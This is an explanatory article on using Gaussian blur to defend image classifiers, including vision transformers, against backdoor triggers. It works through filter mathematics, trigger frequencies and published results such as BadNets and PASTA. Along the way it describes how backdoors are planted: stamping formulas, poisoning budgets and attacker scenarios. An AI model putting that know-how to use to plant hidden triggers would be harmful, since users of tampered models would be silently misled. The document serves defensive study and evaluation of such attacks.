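# Gaussian smoothing as a defence against backdoor triggers in images

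## Backdoor triggers, and where a smoothing filter is placed

In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with an image classifier or its training data so that a pattern they choose, called the trigger, makes the classifier produce an output they choose. On images without the trigger, the classifier works about as well as one that hasn't been tampered with, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. Gaussian smoothing, also called Gaussian blur, is among the defences that need the least computation. It blurs every image slightly before classification, which may destroy the trigger, since triggers often consist largely of fine detail. The classifier relies on fine detail too, and published results differ widely on how much the blur reduces accuracy and how reliably it stops the attack.

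### Planting a backdoor

The simplest way to plant a backdoor comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. They copied a random share of the training images and lit up either a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, a spot that is always dark in the originals. They gave the copies whatever label they wanted the trigger to produce, added them to the training set and retrained the network without changing its architecture. Because the bright corner predicted the false label perfectly, the network learned that association along with the digits.

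Gu and colleagues ran the single-pixel attack 90 times, once for every way of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and in some runs it was slightly lower. The backdoored network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of stamped images. The method also worked on photographs of American traffic signs. With a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the backdoored network labelled 90.3% of stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without the backdoor. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

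Later papers write the stamping step as a formula. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, a paper on attacking vision transformers (networks that cut an image into square patches and weigh each patch against the others), give the common form as

x' = x(1 − m) + t·m

Here x is the clean image, t is the trigger pattern, x' is the triggered image, and m is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the trigger replaces what was there. For a patch, m can be read as a separate value for each pixel, 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. A small m across the whole picture gives a faint overlay. If a pixel has brightness 0.3 and the trigger is white (t = 1), the pixel becomes 1 at m = 1. At m = 0.2 it becomes 0.44, which a person might not notice. Subtracting x from both sides shows that the attacker has added m(t − x) to the image, which a defence has to remove. PASTA's own trigger is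 a variant that adds a weak pattern to the pixels of one patch without first dimming them.

### Three measures

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), instead uses a formula that averages over the whole test set, including images that already belong to the attacker's class. With ten equally common classes, that formula would give a perfect classifier with no backdoor an attack success rate of 10%.

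The attack success rate measures only how often the model assigns triggered images to the attacker's class, so a defence can lower it without restoring the right answers. If a blur cuts the rate from 100% to 5%, the other 95% of triggered images have escaped the attacker's class, but any number of them may have landed in some third class, and blurring can cause such errors by itself. A stop sign that the model now takes for a warning sign still counts as a success for the defence. A third number is therefore needed, accuracy on triggered images, which is the share of them that the model assigns to their original class. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this robust accuracy in *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences, and point out that it and the attack success rate can add up to at most 1. Any shortfall from 1 is the share of triggered images that escaped the attacker's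 class but are still misclassified.

Across the benchmark's pairings of attack and defence, that distance was smallest on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes. It grew with the number of classes, through a traffic-sign set with 43 and CIFAR-100 with 100 to Tiny ImageNet with 200. Wu and colleagues suggest that the right label is harder to recover when there are more wrong ones to choose from. The datasets also differ in difficulty, since the same network reaches 93.65% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet. But the traffic signs are easier than CIFAR-10 (98.11%) and still show a larger distance, which favours Wu and colleagues' explanation.

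BackdoorBench also combines the measures into single scores. Its defence effectiveness rate takes the drop in attack success, subtracts the drop in clean accuracy, adds 1 and halves the result, counting any negative drop as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. A blur that cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and clean accuracy from 94% to 84% scores 0.85. The three separate measures are more informative, because the score leaves out accuracy on triggered images and gives equal weight to a point of clean accuracy and a point of attack success, which few operators of a real system would readily accept.

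Published results need careful reading because papers use the same abbreviation for different measures. In *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021), "BA" is accuracy on clean images. *Mask and Restore* (2023), which compares several test-time image transformations against a 2×2 coloured trigger, uses "BA" for accuracy on backdoored images and "CA" for accuracy on clean images. Many evaluations omit accuracy on backdoored images. Liu and colleagues, for instance, report only clean accuracy and attack success rate in their tests of Gaussian filtering.

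### What the attacker controls and what the defender holds

Some attackers can only add images to a training set. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data, such as an insider on a data-collection team. They attacked face recognition, and one of their triggers was a pair of reading glasses. Adding about 50 poisoned images to some 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. The poisoning budget (the number or share of training images the attacker alters) was roughly one image in 12,000.

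The defender in this situation holds the contaminated dataset and trains the model, and so can inspect, discard or blur any training image. But the contaminated images are hard to find when they make up only one in 12,000. A filter is attractive partly because the defender can apply it to the whole set without finding them first.

Other attackers supply the finished model. In the main scenario of Gu and colleagues, a user sends an architecture and a training set to an outside company, receives trained weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set reaches an agreed level. The company may poison the data, change the training settings or set the weights by hand. The backdoored model passes validation because the validation images contain no trigger. The user cannot find the poisoned images by inspecting the training set, because only the company has them. In a second scenario,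 the user downloads a model from a public repository and adapts it. For PASTA, Liu and colleagues also assume a provider that fully controls the architecture, weights and training.

As Wu and colleagues note, an attacker who controls training can shape the trigger and the weights together. Such an attacker can also plan for a filter. Many of the defences in BackdoorBench assume that the defender has only the suspect model and a small set of clean images. A customer who can reach the model only through a web interface has just the images to be classified and the model's answers.

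### The filter

A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel by a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights from a bell curve. OpenCV's *Image Filtering*, the documentation of a widely used image-processing library, defines the weights along one dimension as

G_i = α · exp(−(i − c)² / 2σ²)

where i counts the pixels across the window, c is the middle position, and σ (sigma) is the width of the bell curve. The factor α scales the weights so that they sum to 1, which keeps an area of uniform colour exactly as bright as it was. The window size is the number of pixels across, always odd so that there is a middle one.

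For a three-pixel window with σ = 1, the Gaussian curve has height 1 at the centre and exp(−½) ≈ 0.607 at each neighbour. Dividing these heights by their sum, 2.213, gives weights of 0.274, 0.452 and 0.274. Applying them along the rows and then along the columns is equivalent to a 3×3 filter with weights of 0.204 for the middle pixel, 0.124 for each of the four beside it and 0.075 for each corner. A lone white pixel on a black background therefore keeps about a fifth of its brightness, and the rest spreads over the eight pixels around it.

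At the edge of an image, part of the window hangs over the border, so the filter needs a rule for the missing pixels. The options in the OpenCV documentation include repeating the outermost pixels and assuming a constant such as zero. The choice matters because attackers often put triggers in corners. With σ = 1, a lone white pixel in the very corner keeps about 20% of its brightness if the missing pixels count as black, and about 53% if the filter repeats the edge, because the filter then copies the trigger outwards and averages the copies back in.

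"3×3" alone does not say how strong the blur is. The same window can leave an image untouched or come close to a plain average of nine pixels, depending on σ:

| σ | Weight of each neighbour | Weight of the centre | Brightness a lone pixel keeps after a 3×3 filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.787 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 0.239 | 0.522 | 27% |
| 1.0 | 0.274 | 0.452 | 20% |
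| 2.0 | 0.319 | 0.362 | 13% |

When the user gives a window size but no σ, OpenCV's documented rule is σ = 0.3 × ((window − 1) × 0.5 − 1) + 0.8, which gives 0.8 for a window of 3, 1.1 for 5 and 1.4 for 7. The source code differs slightly from this rule. It uses fixed weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for a three-pixel window, which correspond to a σ of about 0.85, and 0.0625, 0.25, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.0625 for a five-pixel window.

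The ambiguity is larger in PyTorch, the deep-learning library that many of these experiments use. Its function *torchvision.transforms.functional.gaussian_blur* follows the same rule as OpenCV. But *GaussianBlur*, PyTorch's transform for image pipelines, by default draws σ at random between 0.1 and 2.0, the whole range of the table. Two researchers could therefore both report a 3×3 Gaussian blur after running quite different defences.

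The default rule also means that comparing a 3×3 filter with a 5×5 one usually changes σ as well as the window size. Widening the window to five pixels while holding σ at 0.8 lowers the centre weight only from 0.522 to 0.499, because the Gaussian is almost zero two pixels from the centre. Letting σ rise to 1.1 with the window lowers it to about 0.37, so most of the extra smoothing comes from σ. OpenCV advises users to set both explicitly, and papers on backdoors would be easier to compare if they reported both. Liu and colleagues give window sizes but not σ, so the strength of their filter has to be inferred.

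Randomised smoothing is a different method from blurring, despite its name. It adds random noise, often Gaussian, to many copies of the input and takes a vote among the predictions. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extends it to backdoors by training many models on differently noised training sets and combining their outputs. Unlike blurring, this gives a mathematical guarantee against sufficiently small triggers.

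### Three placements

A defender can apply the filter to the test images, the training images, or both. Papers do not always emphasise this choice, but these are different defences that suit different defenders.

Filtering only the test images is the least demanding option. The defender needs no extra data, no knowledge of the trigger and no access to the inside of the model, so even someone using the model through a web interface can do it. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) defines the general version, which classifies T(x) instead of the image x, where T is some transformation of the whole image. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) tests a three-pixel Gaussian blur in this position. In a clean-image backdoor, the attacker changes only the labels of training images, not the pixels, so a filter can blur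 the trigger only at test time.

The drawback is that a model trained on sharp images now has to classify blurred ones. *REFINE* (2025) reports that, for a user who has received a backdoored model, transforming the input more strongly lowers the attack success rate but also makes the model less useful. Its evidence comes from two other transformations, one that shrinks and pads the image and one that masks and reconstructs it, so it does not show how much usefulness is lost for a given drop in attack success when the transformation is a blur.

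Applying the filter to the training images alone requires the defender to train the model. The aim is to stop the model from learning the sharp trigger. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* tests its attack against this defence with a Gaussian filter and two other denoising filters. The model trains on smoothed images and is tested on sharp ones, which reverses the mismatch caused by filtering only the test images. Filtering also leaves the false labels in place, so the model may still learn whatever remains of the trigger.

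*FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing selectively in federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send a central server only the model updates. Each participant's device sorts its images by how statistically suspicious they look, discards the worst, blurs the moderately suspicious ones and leaves the rest sharp, so most of the training set keeps its detail. Wehbi and colleagues report that attack success falls by up to 95% relative to undefended federated training, but this figure doesn't measure the effect of blurring alone, because the most suspicious images are also discarded.

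Filtering both the training and test images removes the mismatch, because the model trains on the kind of image it will later classify. But if the training data is poisoned and a faint smudge of the trigger survives the blur, the model can learn the smudge from the falsely labelled images and encounter it again at test time. A defender can avoid this by starting from a suspect model and a few clean images. *Mask and Restore* describes an earlier defence of that kind, DeepSweep, which fine-tunes the infected model on transformed clean images and then transforms each test image before classifying it. DeepSweep uses different transformations for the two steps, including median filters and geometric distortions, so it is related to Gaussian smoothing of both sets but does not test it directly.

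## How a Gaussian filter weakens a trigger

Each pixel of a blurred image is a weighted sum of pixels in the original, so blurring the sum of two images gives the same result as blurring each one and then adding them. A triggered image is the sum of the clean image and the attacker's change, m(t − x). The trace that the trigger leaves after filtering therefore depends only on that change and can be calculated with a little trigonometry.

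### The attenuation factor

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness alternates across an image. Fine texture has a high spatial frequency and broad shading has a low one. The usual measure is ω (omega), the angle a regular wave advances from one pixel to the next, so a wave that repeats every p pixels has ω = 2π/p. The fastest alternation a pixel grid can hold is alternating light and dark pixels, which repeats every two pixels and has ω = π. An area of uniform brightness has ω = 0.

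Suppose that the brightness along a row of pixels rises and falls around mid-grey as cos(ωn), where n is the position of the pixel. A symmetric filter gives the central pixel a weight c0, and gives the pixels k steps to the left and right the same weight ck. The filtered value at position n is

c0 cos(ωn) + Σ ck [cos(ω(n − k)) + cos(ω(n + k))]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to the edge of the window. The two cosines in the bracket always add up to 2 cos(kω) cos(ωn). Every term then contains cos(ωn), and the filtered row is H(ω) cos(ωn), with

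H(ω) = c0 + 2Σ ck cos(kω)

The filter changes only the wave's height, which it multiplies by the attenuation factor H(ω). In a uniform area, where the frequency is 0, every cosine equals 1 and the weights sum to 1, so H(0) = 1 and nothing changes. At higher frequencies the cosines shrink and then turn negative, so the neighbours increasingly cancel the central pixel. A filter that keeps low frequencies and weakens high ones is called a low-pass filter.

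A Gaussian filter can run along the rows and then the columns, so its factor for a two-dimensional pattern is the factor for the horizontal frequency times the factor for the vertical one. A pattern that alternates equally in both directions, such as a checkerboard, keeps H(ω)² of its strength. Horizontal or vertical stripes alternate in only one direction, so they keep H(ω). When H(ω) is 0.1, a checkerboard keeps 1% of its strength and stripes of the same fineness keep 10%.

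### Two checkerboards and a 3×3 window

For a three-pixel window, the formula reduces to H(ω) = c0 + 2c1 cos ω. For a checkerboard that alternates every pixel, cos ω is −1, so the factor in each direction is the centre weight minus the weights of both neighbours. At σ = 0.5 this factor is 0.787 − 0.213 = 0.574. Applying it in both directions gives 0.574² = 0.33, so a third of the pattern's strength remains. At σ = 1 the factor is 0.452 − 0.548 = −0.096 and its square is 0.009, so less than a hundredth remains.

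A coarser checkerboard, made of 2×2 blocks, alternates every two pixels, so ω is π/2. The cosine is then zero, and H equals the centre weight. Along a row, each pixel has one neighbour of its own colour and one of the opposite colour, and the two neighbours cancel. The surviving share of the pattern is 0.787² = 0.62 at σ = 0.5 and 0.452² = 0.20 at σ = 1. Doubling the size of the squares therefore lets about 20 times as much of the pattern through a 3×3 filter with σ = 1.

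The table shows the share of a pattern's strength that remains after each filter when the pattern varies equally in both directions. The last column is for a smooth wave that repeats every eight pixels.

| Filter | Alternates every pixel | Alternates every two pixels | Repeats every eight pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 3×3 Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.009 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
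| 3×3 Gaussian, σ = 2 | 0.077 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| 3×3 plain average | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| 5×5 Gaussian, σ = 1.1 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 5×5 plain average | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that covers the whole image with a faint checkerboard, raising and lowering alternate pixels by 10 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A 3×3 filter with σ = 0.5 reduces the 10 steps to about 3. With σ = 1, less than a tenth of a step remains, which will mostly vanish if the software rounds the blurred image back to whole steps. If the checkerboard is made of 2×2 blocks of the same strength, the σ = 1 filter leaves 2 steps.

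### Why more blur can remove less

One row of the table looks wrong because eight times as much of the finest checkerboard survives at σ = 2 as at σ = 1. A larger σ should blur the image more, and it does weaken the two coarser patterns further.

This happens because the window cuts the Gaussian off at its edge. *Blur Filters*, a chapter of MIT's online computer vision textbook, gives the factor for an ideal Gaussian, continuous and unbounded, as exp(−ω²σ²/2), which falls steadily as either the frequency ω or σ increases. But a real filter samples the curve at whole pixels and only within the window, so many properties of the ideal curve hold only approximately, according to the chapter. Its rule of thumb is to keep the samples within three σ of the centre, where the curve has fallen to about 1% of its peak. For σ = 2, that means up to six pixels on each side, or a window 13 pixels wide.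 For the same σ, a 3×3 window stops after one pixel, where the curve is still at 88% of its peak.

The three weights that remain are 0.319, 0.362 and 0.319, which is close to a plain average. In a row that alternates between black and white at every pixel, a white pixel's new value is 0.362 of its own colour plus 0.638 of its black neighbours' colour. If white is 1 and black is −1, the result is −0.277, so the row comes out with black and white swapped and at 28% of its former strength. In a checkerboard, the colours swap once along the rows and once along the columns, which returns them to their original places with 0.277² = 0.077 of their strength.

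Exact cancellation requires the centre pixel to weigh as much as its two neighbours combined, which gives the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 that OpenCV fixes for a three-pixel window. MIT recommends this filter for the same reason, and shows it removing checkerboard noise that a plain 3×3 average only reduces. OpenCV's fixed five-pixel weights are equivalent to applying the three-pixel filter twice, so they also erase the finest checkerboard. They leave 0.06 of a checkerboard of 2×2 blocks, while a single pass of the three-pixel filter leaves 0.25.

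As σ grows in a fixed window, the Gaussian filter approaches a plain average, so the averages in the table are its limits. In a row that alternates every pixel, a three-pixel window contains one pixel of the central colour and two of the other, so averaging multiplies the central value by −1/3, or 0.11 after squaring. A five-pixel window contains three of the central colour and two of the other, which gives 1/5, or 0.04. An example from MIT shows how unevenly a three-pixel average weakens patterns. It turns a row that repeats 0.5, 0.5, −1 into zeros, but leaves the faster alternation of 1 and −1 at a third of its strength.

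Raising σ without widening the window therefore does not reliably strengthen the defence against the finest triggers. A 13-pixel window with σ = 2 would leave less than a millionth of the finest checkerboard, but it would also leave little else of a photograph 32 pixels wide. The table also shows why a defender might prefer a Gaussian to a plain average. The 3×3 Gaussian with σ = 1 leaves less than a quarter as much of the finest checkerboard as a 5×5 average does, and three times as much of the eight-pixel wave.

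### Patches

Many triggers are small patches, which contain a mixture of frequencies. Filtering a patch directly is easier than splitting it into waves.

A 3×3 Gaussian filter with σ = 1 turns a solid white square of 3×3 pixels on a black background into a soft-edged spot in the same place. The central pixel keeps its full brightness because all nine pixels in its window are white. At a corner of the square, the window covers two white pixels out of three in each direction. Their weights are 0.452 and 0.274, which sum to 0.726, so the corner keeps 0.726² = 0.53 of its brightness. The middle pixel of each side keeps 0.73. A grey fringe appears outside the square, with up to 0.27 of full brightness. The area within the square's original outline retains two thirds of its total brightness.

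A larger window weakens the trigger more. A 5×5 window with σ = 1.1 extends past the square even when centred on its middle pixel, so that pixel falls to 0.74 and the corners fall to 0.47.

The solid square can be replaced with a fine pattern of the same size on a mid-grey background, with white pixels at the centre and corners and black ones between them. After the 3×3 filter with σ = 1, every pixel inside the patch differs from the background by at most about 3% of the original contrast. The largest remaining difference is 7.5%, just outside the corners, where there is a faint light smudge because the patch has five white pixels and only four black ones.

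This filter also reduces each patch's energy, the sum of its squared differences from the background. The solid square keeps 54% of its energy, a single bright pixel keeps 13%, and the patterned square keeps 0.6%.

The size of the patch in pixels also matters. A 3×3 blur that noticeably softens a small solid patch does almost nothing to a large one, because a pixel whose neighbours all have its own colour keeps that colour, so the filter leaves the patch's interior unchanged. The interior makes up one of the 9 pixels in a square 3 pixels wide, and 324 of the 400 in a square 20 pixels wide. Networks for larger photographs often take inputs 224 pixels wide, and a patch must be 21 pixels wide to cover the same share of such an input as a 3×3 patch covers on a CIFAR-10 image.

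The calculation therefore supports only part of the usual case for blurring. The filter is very effective against triggers that alternate from pixel to pixel. A solid square, the trigger people most often picture, loses its sharp edges but keeps much of its brightness.

### The frequencies in published triggers

How much of a trigger a blur removes therefore depends on which frequencies the trigger contains. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) examined eight triggers from earlier papers. Three were patches: the white square from *BadNets*, a square from an attack that alters a trained model, and an ordinary picture used as a patch. Two covered much or all of the image: a watermark and a faint overlay of Hello Kitty. Two were perturbations that an algorithm had optimised to be hard to notice, one by limiting the perturbation's overall size and the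 other by limiting the number of altered pixels. The last was a change to a facial feature, such as a smile, made by a generative network.

They applied these triggers to images from CIFAR-10, two sets of traffic signs (one German and one Chinese), and PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures, though not every trigger to every set. They then converted the images with the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, which rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves and gives the strength of each. They averaged the results over 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for PubFig.

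Clean images had most of their energy at low frequencies. This agrees with older studies of natural scenes, which found that the average spectrum falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency. Zeng and colleagues explain this intuitively by noting that colour mostly changes gradually across a photograph, and that sudden jumps, such as the edges of objects, take up few of its pixels. A mild blur therefore preserves most of a clean image's energy, though the classifier may still need some of what the blur removes.

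Images with triggers had much stronger high frequencies in all four datasets. Each cosine wave in the transform spans the whole image, so producing a small square patch takes many waves that reinforce one another inside the square and cancel everywhere else. Only high-frequency waves can produce the patch's abrupt edges, and a narrower patch needs a wider range of frequencies. Because the transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, pasting the patch into a photograph adds these frequencies to the photograph's own.

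A single bright pixel is the extreme case because it contains every frequency equally. The fraction of its brightness that stays in place is therefore the average of the attenuation factor over all frequencies. In one direction that average is c0, because the cosines in the formula average to zero. Over both directions it is c0², so at σ = 1 a lone pixel keeps 0.452², or about 20%, of its brightness.

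Larger triggers have high frequencies for other reasons. A watermark is largely unrelated to the pixels around it, so brightness changes abruptly at its edges. Blending in a second, unrelated picture also makes neighbouring pixels differ more than they would in either picture alone. The optimised perturbation that spreads across the image is itself fine-grained. Zeng and colleagues attribute the high frequencies in the painted facial features to upsampling, the step in which a generative network enlarges a small internal image to full size. Earlier work had found that upsampling leaves high-frequency traces.

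They then built a detector to show how conspicuous these traces were. Its training set paired clean images with copies altered by a white block, a coloured block, random noise, a shadow, or a faint blend with another image. It included none of the triggers under test. They converted the images to frequencies and trained a classifier to tell clean from altered, using a six-layer network for small images and a linear model for PubFig. On CIFAR-10, the German signs and PubFig, the detector caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. For CIFAR-10 images with the white square, the method caught 90.5% when it used frequencies and 1.4% when it used raw pixels.

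The 98.5% detection rate dates from 2021 and applies to the triggers of that time. In the same paper, detection was much weaker for triggers that Zeng and colleagues had designed to be smooth. The figure also leaves out false alarms. Half of the test images were clean, so one can work out the false alarm rate from the reported accuracies. It was about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 1.4% on PubFig, but 12% on the German traffic signs. When Zeng and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 detector on the traffic signs without retraining, it flagged more than 60% of the clean ones. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies reduced that to about 17%.

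The larger limitation for blurring is that a detector can find a trigger by its high frequencies even if the classifier doesn't depend on them, and in that case a blur won't defeat the backdoor. The white square has enough high-frequency content for the detector to catch it nine times out of ten, yet a solid 3×3 square keeps more than half of its energy under a 3×3 filter with σ = 1. The blurred image therefore still has a bright spot in the corner, which may be what the backdoored network learned to respond to.

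### Why attack success can collapse suddenly

Although the attenuation factors change smoothly with σ, attack success can stay near 100% and then collapse over a small range of blur, while clean accuracy declines gradually.

A plausible explanation is that the trigger has to clear a decision threshold. A classifier scores every class and chooses the one with the highest score. On a triggered image, the correct class starts with some lead over the attacker's class, and the attack succeeds if the trigger raises the score of the attacker's class by more than that lead. Suppose that the trigger adds 20 points at full strength and proportionally less when weakened, and that the leads in the test images range from 4 to 6 points. At 30% strength, the trigger adds 6 points and works on practically every image. At 20%, it adds 4 points and works on practically none. A filter would then seem useless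 if it left a third of the trigger, but a complete defence if it left a fifth.

As the blur gets stronger, clean accuracy would fall more gradually than the attack's success rate. The attacker puts the same trigger in every image, so all the triggered images lose the same detail at the same blur strength. Clean images are recognised by different details, so a blur that makes one unrecognisable may leave more than enough detail to recognise another.

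This is a hypothesis, and experiments that weaken triggers without blurring them give it some support. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 patch of black and grey pixels, then changed the brightness of the grey pixels at test time. Making them darker cut attack success sharply, but making them brighter than in training had no effect. A threshold would produce this pattern, since a trigger that is already strong enough gains nothing from being stronger. The pattern is harder to explain if the network needs an exact copy of the trigger, because the brighter patch was not an exact copy either.

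Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, provide a finer scale. They trained a series of small networks on the MNIST digits, each with a white square of a different opacity, and tested every network over the full range of opacities. For the network trained at 50% opacity, attack success was as follows:

| Opacity at test time | Attack success |
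|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% |
| 15% | 13.6% |
| 20% | 43.5% |
| 25% | 78.6% |
| 30% | 91.9% |

With no trigger, the success rate was 9.8%, about what one would expect if the count includes digits that already belong to the attacker's class. Doubling the opacity from 15% to 30% took the attack from near failure to near certainty, and raising it from there to 100% could add only 8 points of success. Success changes steeply with opacity but not all at once, as one would expect if the leads vary from image to image.

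The trigger opacity at which the attack starts to succeed depends on how the attacker trained the network. At a test opacity of 15%, the network trained with a 50% opaque trigger gave the attacker's label 13.6% of the time, and the one trained with a 20% opaque trigger did so 89.8% of the time. On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues mixed triggers of 100% and 10% opacity in the training set. Attack success at the least favourable test opacity was 92.77%, compared with 10.61% for the best attack that used a single opacity. If thresholds do explain the collapse, a defender cannot assume that a level of blur that is safe for one model is safe for another.

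Fading a trigger, however, changes neither the shape of the patch nor the rest of the picture, whereas blurring changes both. The attack clearly depends on the patch's shape and position, since Li and colleagues found that moving their patch by two or three pixels, at full brightness, cut attack success from 100% to below 50%. A blurred patch might therefore fail because the network no longer detects its outline, even though it is still bright enough.

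In another experiment, they added random noise to the test images of a backdoored network whose clean accuracy was normally about 94%. At the highest noise level they report, clean accuracy had fallen to 36.4%, but attack success was still 100%. Noise changes the individual pixels of a patch but leaves their average the same, so it does not necessarily weaken the trigger's effect on the network. A blur has an advantage over noise only when it removes more of the trigger than of the details that identify the object.

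A direct test would blur triggered images in small steps of σ and record the attack success rate and the scores for the correct class and the attacker's class. If the threshold explanation is right, the push should shrink in line with the attenuation factor, and success should collapse where the push falls to the typical lead. Doubling the trigger's strength should also make up for a filter that halves it. The results of Yang and colleagues fit that last prediction only in part. On CIFAR-10, a 3×3 Gaussian filter with σ = 2 stopped their finest checkerboard even at double strength. More of the pattern should have survived that filter than survived a plain 3×3 average at normal strength, yet the plain average did not stop the attack. The attack's success must therefore depend on more than how much of the trigger survives.

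## The case that smoothing works at little cost

A customer who can only use a classifier over the web can't retrain the model, prune its weights or inspect its training images, and many published defences require at least one of these. *BDFirewall* (2025) describes such defences as often impractical for end users and smaller organisations. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for models that locate objects in images, assumes a user who knows nothing about the attack, has no training data, and can only send images and read the results. Other defences don't need the weights but still need some clean images, a requirement that Abdelnaby (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, lists as an obstacle to deployment.

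A Gaussian filter meets all these restrictions, and it also outputs an image that the model can classify. If a detector only flags a photograph of a road sign as suspicious, the user still has no label for the sign. A filter that removes the trigger may let the model classify the sign correctly.

Smoothing adds almost no computation. A 5×5 Gaussian filter applied along the rows and then the columns needs ten multiplications for each colour value, or about 1.5 million for a 224×224 colour image. ViT-Base, a widely used network that takes images of that size, has about 86 million weights and applies nearly all of them to each of an image's 196 patches, or about 17 billion multiplications. The filter increases that total by less than one part in ten thousand.

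More elaborate ways of cleaning an image are far slower than blurring. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) timed several defences on images 256 pixels wide, using one A100 graphics processor. Shrinking the image and padding it back to size, which is about as simple as blurring, took 0.0047 seconds. ZIP, which blurs the image and then restores it with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), took 1.04 seconds, and two other diffusion-based defences took 12 and 15 seconds. Yu and colleagues object that blurring and similar transformations often degrade the image, but for a classifier this matters only if it leads to more wrong answers.

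### A faint trigger in a vision transformer

The best evidence that smoothing can work with few drawbacks comes from PASTA, an attack on vision transformers by Liu and colleagues. These networks use attention, which weighs every patch of an image against all the others, so a trigger in one patch can directly influence the network's representation of the whole image. Convolutional networks, an older design, build up their representation from small neighbourhoods.

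PASTA's trigger is very faint and fills one patch of 16×16 pixels. Liu and colleagues measured how much it changes an image by taking the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. By that measure, a conventional *BadNets*-style patch of the same width changed images about 20 times more on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs, and about 66 times more on CIFAR-10.

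The attacker trains the trigger and the network together, adjusting each in turn. The training rewards correct answers on clean images and the attacker's answer on triggered ones, and penalises visible changes to the image and shifts in the network's attention. The attacker poisons 2% of the training images, placing the trigger in one of nine patches: the centre of the image, the centres of its four quarters, or the four corners. The finished backdoor responds to the trigger almost anywhere in the image, with attack success across all 196 patches averaging 99.97% on CIFAR-10 and 98.87% on the ImageNet subset.

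Liu and colleagues expected a trigger defined in pixels to be vulnerable to image transformations, and tested Gaussian filters with 3×3 and 5×5 windows. Before filtering, every version of the attack succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. The table shows attack success after filtering.

| Where the trigger appears | CIFAR-10, 3×3 | CIFAR-10, 5×5 | ImageNet subset, 3×3 | ImageNet subset, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
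| One fixed patch | 91.21% | 27.53% | 62.30% | 1.17% |
| One random patch | 78.32% | 18.16% | 34.38% | 0.78% |
| Ten fixed patches | 100% | 82.22% | 100% | 4.49% |
| Ten random patches | 99.80% | 61.32% | 99.21% | 3.32% |
| Twenty random patches | 100% | 67.57% | 99.21% | 5.66% |

For a trigger in a single patch, the 3×3 filter is a poor defence on CIFAR-10 and the 5×5 filter a fairly good one. On the ImageNet subset, the average for a single patch is 48.34% with the smaller window and 0.98% with the larger. (Liu and colleagues give the 3×3 average on CIFAR-10 as 86.72%, but their two results average 84.77%.)

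Smoothing barely changed accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was between 95.7% and 97.7% before smoothing and changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, sometimes upwards. On the ImageNet subset, the largest loss was 1.56 points, and accuracy rose in two of the ten comparisons. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 512, so each comparison probably used 512 images. If so, smoothing caused a net loss of three correct answers out of 5,120 on CIFAR-10 and 25 out of 5,120 on the ImageNet subset.

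The backdoored network's accuracy on the ImageNet subset was 96% in the main experiments but only 80% to 86% in this test, even before any filtering. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they may have used a smaller transformer here, as they did in some of their other tests. Blurring reduced accuracy only slightly in this test, but it's less certain that the loss would be as small for the more accurate network.

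Other studies report much larger losses. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* measured a loss of 17.40 points on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 Gaussian filter on the training images. Image size may explain some of the gap, since the patch positions Liu and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 imply that they enlarged its 32-pixel images to 224 pixels.

A 5×5 filter leaves the inner 144 of a solid patch's 256 pixels unchanged, so it could hardly have stopped a solid square of this size. The results therefore imply that the backdoor depends largely on fine texture within the patch, which would fit Zeng and colleagues' finding that the optimised triggers they examined had strong high frequencies.

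### Blurring against more elaborate defences

Liu and colleagues had designed the attack, which would have looked stronger if the filter had failed. But they were also looking for a countermeasure to publish with it, so they had reasons to want either result. Still, the filter did better than the more specialised defences in the same study.

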